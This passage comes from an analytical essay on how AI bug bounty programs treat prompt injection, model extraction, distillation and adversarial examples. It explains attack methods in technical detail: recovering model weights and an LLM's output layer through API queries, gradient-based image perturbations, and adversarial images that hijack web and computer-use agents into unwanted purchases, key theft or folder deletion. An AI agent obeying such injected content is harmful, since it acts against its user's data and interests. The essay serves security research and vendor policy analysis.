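| Infers whether a record was in the training data, or sensitive facts about the data as a whole | Confidential / general or public | Moderate / Low |
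| Recovers another user's input | Confidential / general or public | Important / Low |
| Recovers the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model | Any sensitivity | Not in scope |

"Confidential" in the table includes Microsoft's "highly confidential" grade. For secrets, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is, and the attacker must also be able to infer it accurately enough. For prompt injections and adversarial examples, the rating depends on how the attack affects another user and how much that user has to do for the attack to work.

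In the earlier example of an email containing hidden text, the flaw's severity is critical if the assistant reads new mail on its own and forwards a contract to the attacker, and important if the victim has to click a link first. If the hidden text only makes the assistant include an insult in its summary, the triager hands the report over as a content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses under its separate principles for responsible AI.

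That handover is the weakest part of the procedure. Suppose the hidden text makes the summary show the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's. The victim may then send the attacker money, yet on a literal reading this is a content-related issue, because the attacker has only influenced the output. If the attacker had changed the details on the invoice itself, security engineers would call it a breach of integrity.

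Microsoft is also inconsistent. It rates manipulated content shown to other users as critical if the attacker poisoned the model, but as a content-related issue if the attacker used a prompt injection. Poisoning can affect everyone who uses a model, which justifies some difference in severity but doesn't explain why only poisoning counts as a security flaw. Google's older rules were better suited to the bank details case, because they covered injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims.

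Microsoft's triagers have some discretion. Microsoft describes the table as guidelines, takes ease of exploitation into account, and reserves the right to classify flaws the table doesn't cover. The Copilot attack may be an example. РБК-Україна calls it critical even though it required a click, which would normally make its severity rating "important".

The table gives content-related issues no severity rating, and ratings can affect which flaws Microsoft addresses when its engineers are short of time. In spring 2026, an Anthropic model found flaws in Microsoft's products faster than engineers could fix them, and the company concentrated on those rated critical or important, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. Internal documents included plans to deal with moderate flaws eventually and did not mention low ones. These were ordinary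 software flaws rather than content-related issues.

### Google's case against rewards for content issues

When Google launched its separate AI program in October 2025, it gave a broader reason for excluding content issues. In a post quoted by SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google wrote that a reward program was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The program was meant to bring security and abuse reports straight to Google and reward them promptly. Google still wanted users to report jailbreaks and similar problems, but through the feedback buttons in its products.

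Google vice presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the company uses in-product feedback as the reporting channel because it records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behaviour and then carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

The point about details is a good reason to use the feedback button, but it has little to do with payment. Google could let a researcher submit feedback in the product and then cite that feedback when claiming a reward.

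The point about training is stronger. If engineers improve a model by training it on many examples, any one example is worth little, and paying for each would encourage people to produce them in bulk. That would be an expensive mistake, since programs already receive too many reports produced with AI tools. But the argument applies much more to individual bad answers than to new attack methods, which may reveal a weakness that thousands of ordinary complaints would not.

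In 2024, Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other flaws excluded from its bounty program. A grant pays for the work whether or not the finding is new, so Google doesn't have to decide which of two similar jailbreaks came first. Google also hoped the research would produce objective ways to rate jailbreaks and identify duplicates, so it evidently thought it might overcome some of the obstacles to paying bounties for them.

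Google's new rules were partly meant to end confusion. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, the security managers who announced them, admitted that the scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Even so, TechRadar included prompt injections among the flaws Google would pay for, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* and SecurityWeek listed them as out of scope. The accounts are compatible if Google excludes injections that only change a model's words and accepts those that change a victim's account or leak data. The exclusions for forbidden content and hallucinations were still in place in 2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

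### Do AI flaws need their own rules?

People who see no need for new rules judge a flaw by its result. This avoids arguments about terminology, and many programs already work this way. Piao and colleagues found that 20 of the 33 programs that published rewards for AI flaws used the same scale as for other flaws.

Under its "In Scope By Default" policy, Microsoft pays for serious flaws that its individual programs would once have excluded. It had paid more than $800,000 for such flaws by 2026, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The policy also covers third-party components, so researchers have less need to work out whose code failed.

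Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors seem to share this view, because 82% have no specific rules on AI flaws. This is weak evidence, since the 82% includes the 96 companies with no channel for security reports, and many of the others may never have considered the question.

The case for separate rules is that AI flaws may not reproduce reliably, have endless variants and may require retraining to fix. Google adopted separate rules in October 2023, when *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) announced a bounty program specific to generative AI. Separate rules can also be easier to follow. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* credits the later AI program with giving researchers a clearer idea of scope and rewards.

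In practice, Google and Microsoft combine the two approaches by using AI-specific definitions to describe an attack, then mostly applying an ordinary security test to its result. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's AI program covers a flaw if interaction with a generative model is integral to it, but the reporter must still demonstrate a clear threat. Under these rules, a stolen contract would be treated much the same whichever view a vendor held.

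The main disagreement is over whether a safeguard's failure counts as damage in itself. With ordinary software it often does, and a researcher who gets past a login page can earn a bounty without reading anyone's messages because it's clear what the login protects. A model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon protects the general public, who have no account with the vendor and aren't covered by its severity table. To pay for a failure of this kind, a vendor has to decide which refusals matter, how complete a forbidden answer must be, and how often the attack must work.

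OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that this is possible for a narrow range of dangers by testing jailbreaks against fixed sets of forbidden questions. Piao and colleagues see these efforts as following a familiar pattern, in which companies release products with known weaknesses and improve the defenses as researchers break them. They quote the security engineer Ross Anderson on how the older software industry worked: "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

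## Why is model extraction accepted almost everywhere it is mentioned?

Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors accept model extraction because their own intellectual property is at risk. That is probably one reason, but it doesn't explain why vendors pay so little for it, or why their bounty programs don't cover the largest campaigns to copy their models. Another reason is that extraction resembles an ordinary leak. The vendor knows the secret, so a triager can compare it with what the researcher recovered.

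### Solving for the weights of a small model

The simplest target is a logistic regression, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. Suppose an email provider uses one to detect phishing. It looks at three features of a message: whether it contains a link, whether it asks for payment, and whether the sender is in the user's contacts. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability *p*:

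log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

The left side is called the log-odds. An attacker chooses the features and sees *p*, so each query gives one linear equation with four unknowns, the three weights and the bias. The attacker can solve for all four with four suitable queries.

| Link, payment, contact | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.269 | −1.0 | b = −1.0 |
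| 1, 0, 0 | 0.731 | 1.0 | w₁ = 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − (−1.0) = 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.076 | −2.5 | w₃ = −2.5 − (−1.0) = −1.5 |

Copying a model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries. None of the resulting equations can follow from the others, so sending the same message twice doesn't help. The attacker now has a perfect copy and can calculate, without asking the provider, that a message with all three features scores exactly 50%. The attacker can also see that writing from a contact's hacked account lowers the score by more than a payment request raises it.

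In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on models trained on public data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. At the prices Google then charged, stealing a model would have cost less than $0.10. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so copying a model trained on a million records takes no more queries than copying one trained on a thousand with the same number of features.

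The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. Copying an Amazon model that recognized handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions, took between 1,150 and 4,013 queries on BigML. A small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters was harder to copy because its equations aren't linear, but 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with it more than 99.9% of the time.

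One defense is to return only the answer, "phishing" or "not phishing", without the probability. Against this defense, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, but they could still make copies that were more than 99% accurate.

A stolen model can also harm people other than its owner. In one experiment, the researchers copied a face recognition model and used the copy to reconstruct recognizable faces of the 40 people in its training data. This took about 41,000 queries. They estimated that reconstructing the faces by querying the original directly would take about 800,000.

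### Recovering one layer of a language model

Large language models have far more parameters, and researchers can't simply write down equations for all of them. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to recover the last layer.

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, called its hidden state. The last layer turns these into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has *l* tokens, the layer is a table of weights **W** with *l* rows and *h* columns, and

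scores = W × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens but hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

A tiny model might have a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens. If the score for "cat" is the first number and the score for "dog" is the second, the score for "fish" could be their sum, whatever the prompt. All five scores are computed from the same two numbers, so they contain only two independent pieces of information. An attacker who has collected two lists of scores that aren't multiples of each other will find that every later list is a weighted sum of those two.

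The same is true of a real model, except that the attacker needs *h* lists before new ones stop adding anything. In linear algebra terms, the scores lie in an *h*-dimensional space. An attacker can learn the width of the hidden layer by collecting scores for many random prompts and counting the independent directions among them. Rounding errors make the count slightly imprecise, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the remaining directions suddenly became negligible. They tested six open models whose widths were public, and for five of them the result was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

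The attacker can also use the directions to recover the layer's weights, **W**, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible *h* × *h* matrix. Multiplying **W** by such a matrix and applying the inverse to the hidden state leaves every score unchanged, so the attacker can't tell from the scores which version the model uses.

#### Getting the scores

No commercial service showed customers the complete list of scores. OpenAI's programming interface (API) returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a "logit bias" setting, for example to stop a model from using a particular word.

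Together, these two features exposed the rest. The attacker picks the most likely token as a reference, adds a large bias *B* to another token to push it into the top five, and reads both log-probabilities. Then

score of token − score of reference = (log-probability of token − log-probability of reference) − B

Suppose *B* is 30, and the log-probabilities are about 0 for the boosted token and −15 for the reference. Then the boosted token's original score was 0 + 15 − 30 = −15 relative to the reference. The attacker can measure four tokens at a time this way, then repeat the process for the rest of the vocabulary and for thousands of prompts.

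With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layer of two of its older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, they found only the width, for about $200, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the width and asked them not to publish it.

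#### What the vendors changed

OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense Carlini and colleagues proposed was to forbid customers from using logit bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same request. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it completely. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can keep adjusting the biases until the model outputs a different token, then work out the tokens' scores from the size of the adjustment.

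The researchers recovered only the model's last layer. In LLaMA 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 8,192, that layer contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers, because the operations between layers aren't linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the last layer, though its width helps a competitor estimate the model's size.

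This attack avoids most of the difficulties that vendors cite when they refuse reports of AI flaws. OpenAI could check the result against its own records, the method worked repeatedly, and engineers had a specific setting to change, a combination that is rare with jailbreaks.

### What the rules mean by theft

Vendors treat some kinds of model extraction very differently from others. Someone can steal a model by copying its files from a server or by working out its weights through queries. They can also imitate it by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. A narrower kind of extraction targets text that the vendor keeps hidden, such as the system prompt or the model's reasoning before it answers.

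| What the outsider obtains | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | In scope if exact and confidential | Rated as ordinary information disclosure | Probably in scope as "other" proprietary information |
| Weights inferred through queries | In scope if exact and confidential | Critical if confidential | Probably in scope as "other" proprietary information |
| An imitation trained on answers | Out of scope if inexact | Not named | Not named |
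| Hidden reasoning | Not named | Not named | In scope if proprietary |
| System prompt | In scope only if it contains sensitive information | Out of scope | Not named |

The Google column uses the criteria Google published in October 2023. Google's separate AI program, launched in October 2025, still covers model theft, which NDTV's *Google Is Offering Up To Rs 26 Lakh For Finding Bugs* describes as taking proprietary parameters or details of the architecture. The OpenAI column covers the safety program OpenAI opened in March 2026.

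#### Exact weights and working copies

Google's 2023 wording fits language models poorly. It requires the "exact architecture or weights", but Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees only the scores can recover the last layer of a standard language model only up to an unknown transformation. On a literal reading, Google could reject a copy that answers every prompt exactly as the original does. It is also unclear whether recovering one layer would be enough, or whether the model's exact width counts as "architecture".

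Microsoft's definition is more practical. Its example of model stealing is making a "functionally equivalent copy" using only the model's responses. The copied phishing filter would meet both companies' standards, but a copy of a language model that differs from the original only by a harmless transformation would clearly meet only Microsoft's.

Google's requirement sensibly prevents researchers from claiming a bounty for a rough imitation of a chatbot, which anyone can train from the chatbot's answers. Requiring the copy to match the original's answers to a stated accuracy would do the same without demanding something impossible.

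#### System prompts and hidden reasoning

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* (last updated October 20, 2026) specifically excludes attempts to leak all or part of the system prompt, even though the prompt is also the vendor's property and some companies put a lot of work into writing one.

Microsoft doesn't explain why it excludes system prompt leaks, but there is a plausible technical reason. A model has to read its system prompt to follow it, so the text is always available for the model to repeat, and blocking one way of asking leaves many others. It is safer to keep secrets out of the prompt. Leaking an email assistant's prompt does little damage if the prompt only tells it to be brief and polite. The leak would be serious if it exposed the password to a customer database, and Google's exception for sensitive information would cover it. Microsoft's blanket exclusion is harder to defend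 in that case, although a researcher who showed that the password worked could presumably report it as an ordinary access flaw.

Hidden reasoning is valuable to a competitor. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a rival can use those steps to train its own model to solve similar problems. OpenAI's program covers leaks of this reasoning, so a researcher can qualify for a bounty without stealing any weights.

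But a competitor can obtain useful reasoning without getting access to anything hidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave Anthropic's model Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it, step by step. Claude was writing a new explanation, which might differ from any reasoning it had actually used. That explanation could still be good training material, but a program for leaks of proprietary information probably wouldn't cover it.

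### Distillation in 2026

Distillation is an ordinary way to make a smaller, cheaper model. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. AI companies regularly do this with their own models. The dispute is about companies that do it with someone else's model, against the owner's terms.

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI warned a US House committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American work. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting models' reasoning and now combined generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training on judgments of which answers were better.

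Anthropic published more detailed figures on February 23. It accused three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

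These figures work out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a legitimate heavy user could easily reach. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Such a prompt is harmless on its own and becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

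Some details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't released until August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still have come out after the period they give. The public also can't check most of the account data behind the accusations, including Anthropic's.

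Independent evidence shows that distillation of American models is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and The Straits Times published the results in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using American models to generate answers and computer code, and companies building software to automate the process. This evidence does not support the specific claims about fraudulent accounts.

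China has rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Chinese officials have also defended distillation as a standard technique. Critics point out that the American companies have also been accused of training on books and articles without permission. That weakens the companies' moral case, though it doesn't make fraudulent accounts more acceptable.

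#### Why distillation isn't a bounty problem

Vendors have fought distillation by banning accounts, checking customers' identities and sharing information about suspicious traffic. Bans have limited effect because resellers run large networks of accounts and replace those they lose. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Developers can also buy records of conversations from people who used a model legitimately, which is hard to stop, according to Tom's Hardware.

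The American agencies recommend making the answers less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists methods such as limiting the depth of reasoning, varying the style, and sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. A legitimate customer who looks suspicious may therefore pay for a strong model and unknowingly receive a weaker one. A security researcher testing an extraction attack would be especially likely to look suspicious, because the attack requires huge numbers of repetitive queries.

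In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. Distillation is not in itself illegal, as The Straits Times notes, and no AI vendor appears to have sued a competitor over it.

A bounty program could do little about most of this. The model is answering questions as intended, so an outside researcher has no malfunction to report. Only the vendor can see the pattern across thousands of accounts, and it already knows that people can train on its answers. A bounty can help with the defenses around the model, though. OpenAI's safety program, for example, covers ways to bypass its controls on automated use, so a researcher could earn a reward for showing how a distiller might run thousands of accounts undetected.

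### Does the vendor's property explain the rules?

In its 2023 criteria, Google explains that models contain "sensitive intellectual property" and that it places a high priority on protecting them. Google and Microsoft both decide whether to accept a model extraction report based on whether the model is confidential, which makes sense if the purpose is to protect a secret.

The rewards suggest that Google and Microsoft are less concerned about model extraction than about some other flaws. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports that Google's October 2025 program pays up to $5,000 for model theft, compared with $20,000 for taking harmful actions in a victim's account. NDTV's list of Google's categories, ranked by severity, puts model theft below flaws that help with phishing. Microsoft rates the theft of confidential weights as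 critical, but it pays at most $8,000 for inferring secrets through Copilot's answers and up to $30,000 for code injection.

Those rewards are tiny compared with the cost of training a model. DeepSeek's published training cost was $5.6 million, which the American agencies consider misleadingly low, and even that is more than 1,000 times Google's maximum reward for model theft. A criminal could surely sell a complete copy of a leading model for more than $5,000.

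The low rewards make it unlikely that vendors accept these reports only to protect their property. If that were the only reason, they would also have more reason to accept leaked system prompts. Low rewards don't prove that vendors place little value on their models, because companies also spend money on protecting weights in other ways, and a bounty also reflects how likely an attack is and how much a typical report would reveal. Google may expect to receive fragments, such as the width of a layer, rather than complete models.

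Programs probably accept model extraction because it exposes a valuable secret and vendors can act on the reports. The secret belongs to someone other than the attacker, so there is a clear victim. The vendor can check whether the extracted information is correct and can often change the interface that leaked it. Accepting the category also means paying few bounties, because few people can extract anything important from a large model through queries, while jailbreaks are much easier to produce.

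This would also explain why so few policies mention extraction. Companies that rent their models have no secret weights of their own to lose. Even Microsoft, which develops models, tells researchers who find flaws in the OpenAI models behind Copilot to report them to OpenAI.

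## When does an adversarial example count as a vulnerability?

Someone who copies a model can also use the copy to work out how to fool the original. The phishing filter in the previous section uses only three features, so any change to them, such as removing a link, is easy to see. An image classifier uses thousands of pixels, and an attacker can fool it by changing all of them too slightly for anyone to notice. Whether this counts as a vulnerability under Google's and Microsoft's rules depends mostly on what the product does with the wrong answer.

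### Why small changes can flip a classifier

Take a simple model that checks whether an uploaded picture shows a weapon. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means "weapon". Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel then pushes the score in the same direction, so

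largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, the score shifts by 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 5. If the score is a log-odds, as in the phishing filter, a shift from −2.5 to 2.5 raises the model's probability that a picture shows a weapon from 7.6% to 92.4%. The attacker can also lower a score by the same amount to hide a real weapon.

Random noise of the same size does far less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. Its typical effect is ε × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²), which here is about 0.16, or roughly a thirtieth of the attacker's shift. A classifier can therefore classify grainy photos well and still fail on a calculated change. If the weights stay the same size, the gap is wider for larger pictures, because the attacker's shift grows with the number of pixels, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of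 that number.

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But an attacker who has the network can calculate its gradient, which lists how much the network's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. For small changes, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with the gradient in place of the weights. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found tiny changes that made image networks misclassify pictures, and the same altered pictures often fooled other networks too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples*, blamed this near-linear behaviour and used it for an attack with a single step:

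altered picture = original + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The sign is +1 or −1, so this is the same move as before. Many later attacks take a series of smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Calculating a gradient requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. An attacker can instead use public models to alter the picture and hope that the altered picture also fools the secret model.

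### Two rules applied to three cases

Google's October 2023 criteria accept an altered input if it reliably fools a security control to an attacker's advantage, and refuse it if there is no convincing attack or path to harm. Google still had the same wording in a copy of its rules from March 2025. (Piao and colleagues attribute the accompanying definition to Microsoft, but it is Google's.)

Microsoft calls this flaw "input perturbation". In its 2023 explanation, Microsoft asks the researcher to alter a valid input, show that the change consistently causes an error, and demonstrate a security impact. The rating in its severity table then depends on whether the attacker gets another user's data or acts with that user's privileges.

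| Case | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| A photo app mislabels the attacker's own holiday photo | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A malicious file passes a malware classifier | In scope if the method is reliable | Unclear |
| An altered image makes an agent act against its user | Probably in scope if it changes the user's account or data | Critical or important |

#### The holiday photo

If someone alters a beach photo so that their own app files it under "snow", nobody else is affected and neither company would pay. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports a more impressive attack, in which GPT-5, Gemini and Claude described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The attack worked on the ordinary browser versions of these products, so it works outside a laboratory, but neither company would pay for it either, because a bounty report would need to show how the attack harms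 someone else.

The victim could be someone who asks a model to check a picture. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes showing Claude Opus 4.6 an AI-generated image of a woman beside an altered copy. Claude firmly identified them as two different people. Even a screenshot of an altered image fooled reverse image search. A propagandist could post such a picture so that suspicious readers who check it get the wrong answer from a tool they trust. Microsoft would probably still classify this as a content-related issue, since the attacker only influences the output. Neither of Google's two rows covers this case, because there is a path to user harm but a chatbot's description of a photo isn't normally a security control.

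#### The malicious file

A malware author has less freedom than someone editing a photo, because the program must still run afterwards, but can often add data that the program never uses. A malware classifier is a security control, so Google's rule covers a method that gets files past it. One missed file would be weak evidence, since every detector misses some. A convincing report would show that most of the files the classifier originally blocked get through after they are altered, and still work.

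Microsoft's rating is harder to predict. In 2023 it promised a higher severity when a manipulated response was "used to make decisions that affect other users", which describes a malware classifier well. The June 2026 copy of its severity table doesn't include that test for altered inputs. The classifier's mistake doesn't itself expose anyone's data, although the malware may steal it later. If triagers count what the malware does, they would probably rate the flaw "important", because the victim usually has to open the file. Otherwise, it is a content-related issue.

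#### The agent

An agent choosing a product on a shopping site isn't operating a security control, so this case fits Google's perturbation row badly, but Google's 2023 criteria also accepted anything else that clearly qualified as a security or abuse issue. The categories SecurityWeek reported for the October 2025 program mostly describe effects, such as changing a victim's account, and don't mention adversarial perturbation by name. A researcher would therefore do better to start a report with the unwanted purchase than with the altered pixels.

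Microsoft treats a flaw much the same whether it is called an adversarial example or a prompt injection. Its 2023 explanation lists specially crafted images among the ways to inject a command, and its severity table gives injected commands and altered inputs the same ratings. Spending a user's money without permission would presumably count as acting with that user's privileges.

### Why so few policies mention adversarial examples

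The policies that Piao and colleagues studied had only five entries for adversarial examples. Adversarial attacks and attacks on instruction tuning together made up more than 64% of the AI security papers they counted over four years at leading security conferences, but adversarial examples and model theft accounted for less than 10% of public incident reports.

Some of this gap comes from what each group needs to show. An academic can alter a thousand public pictures, count how many a public model mislabels and publish the result, while a bounty hunter needs to find a product in which a wrong label hurts someone. Most of the vendors in the study sell products such as chatbots, code assistants and data tools, which are less likely than antivirus software to rely on a classifier alone to protect users. Some vendors may also accept adversarial examples under general rules about bypassing security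 controls.

Criminals usually have easier methods too, a point Apruzzese and colleagues made in the title of their 2023 paper, *"Real attackers don't compute gradients"*. A phisher can reword a message until it gets through. Still, the incident figures probably undercount these attacks, because a fooled detector doesn't raise an alarm.

### How well the attacks work on current products

Tests on commercial models usually alter a picture of one thing to try to make the model describe another. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model. The best earlier attack averaged about 45%.

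These rates depend heavily on how close the description must be to the attacker's target, so they mean little without the similarity threshold used. With a strict threshold of 0.9, the best attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time. That paper tested a different attack on older models, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

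Newer models aren't necessarily safer. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the attack's success rate was 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) sensibly warns that high rates on some models don't make every application equally vulnerable. Most bounty programs will pay for a wrong description only if it leads to a harmful action.

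#### A product photo that attracts clicks

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that step on web agents that take a screenshot of a page, label each clickable item, and ask a model which one to click. The attacker is a seller who controls only one product photo on the page.

The difficulty for the seller is that the item may be number 3 on one visit and number 7 on the next. The researchers therefore rearranged the page many times, with different neighbouring products, and adjusted the photo to minimize

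average over pages of −log P(the model picks the attacker's item)

The attack changed each colour value in the image by at most 16 levels out of 255. Agents discard most of what the model writes and act only on a short command, so targeting the words of that command rather than the whole reply raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The 91.9% is an average over four agent setups and 2,250 tasks. In every task, the agent had picked something else when the photo was unaltered. The strongest earlier attack, from 2025, reached 17.4%. The success rate fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points on page layouts that the researchers hadn't used to prepare the photo. With one agent, 86.9% of complete runs ended in the purchase, booking or choice of provider that the attacker wanted.

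The main limitation is that the researchers attacked fairly small open models whose weights they had. The altered photos worked on closely related models 81% to 94% of the time, but on unrelated models only 4.5% to 23.8%, so a seller who doesn't know which model a shopper's agent uses would usually fail. The researchers also swapped the photos inside their own browser instead of uploading them to a live site, so they didn't test whether a shop's image processing would spoil the attack.

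#### A picture that runs commands

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on an agent that operates a whole computer. While doing a harmless job, such as writing a short work log, the agent visited a web page containing a specially prepared picture. The researchers ran 600 cases on five open models and recorded how far each attack got.

| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the attacker's command | 84.5% |
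| The agent's software accepted it as an action | 47.0% |
| The command changed the computer as intended | 20.3% |

The successful attacks copied private keys, deleted folders or stopped services, and in some cases the agent then resumed its original task. One of the five models wrote the command every time but never carried it out successfully, so measuring only what the models wrote would have ranked the safest model as the most dangerous.

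The attack also failed in all 96 attempts when the researchers moved the picture to eight nearby positions on the page. Its overall success rate of 20.3% would fall short of the 50% that OpenAI requires for agent hijacking, although its 55.8% rate on the most vulnerable model would meet that threshold. Han and colleagues' attack would easily exceed the threshold on the models it was designed for.

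#### Repairs and rewards

Vendors have no easy way to fix the models themselves. Han and colleagues tried compressing the images, but the attack still worked 75.2% of the time. Adding strong random noise cut that to 45.7%, but the agents completed only 58.5% of their ordinary tasks. Replacing the simple item labels with random codes nearly stopped the attack, but the agents completed only 15.9% of ordinary tasks.

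Changing the surrounding software is more promising. Liu and colleagues suggest requiring extra confirmation before an agent runs a terminal command or changes the system. A user who expected a work log would have good reason to refuse a request to copy a private key. Confirmation would help less with shopping, because the attacker's item can be a plausible match for the user's request.

It is hard to tell how much researchers have earned from adversarial examples. In a May 2026 copy of its AI bounty rules, Microsoft offered up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", a category that also includes prompt injection. It offered the same maximum for ordinary flaws such as improper input validation. Google paid more than $400,000 for over 70 reports at an AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, but did not break down the total by type of flaw. Han and colleagues emailed a warning to the developers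 of SeeAct, one of the agents they attacked, before publishing, and mention no reward.

More detail may become public in 2027. At least 30 days after a fix, Google will publish any report that earned $10,000 or more and was submitted to its main program on or after December 1, 2026. It's unclear from the announcement whether this includes reports to its separate AI program.

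## When does a prompt injection earn a reward?

Prompt injection takes only words, not the heavy calculation needed to fool a model with an altered picture, so anyone who can send an email or leave a comment can try it. Vendors usually pay if an outsider's text makes a model misuse someone else's data or account, and refuse if it only makes the model write something wrong. Most disputes are about cases where the victim first clicked a button or opened a folder, or where the vendor says it already knew about the flaw.

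### Why a model obeys the wrong text

When someone asks an email assistant to summarize an inbox, the software around the model combines the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails into one long text, with markers where each part begins. The model reads this text as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. The emails have to influence that prediction, or the model couldn't summarize them. But the model has no separate channel for commands, so a sentence in an email can influence it in the same way as a sentence from the user.

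Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the visitor's text, so that the database treats the text only as data. Language models have no equivalent protection. Developers train them to give some sources priority over others, but this is a learned tendency that the right wording can overcome. Microsoft gives the example of a model that wrongly gives text from an untrusted source priority over its system prompt.

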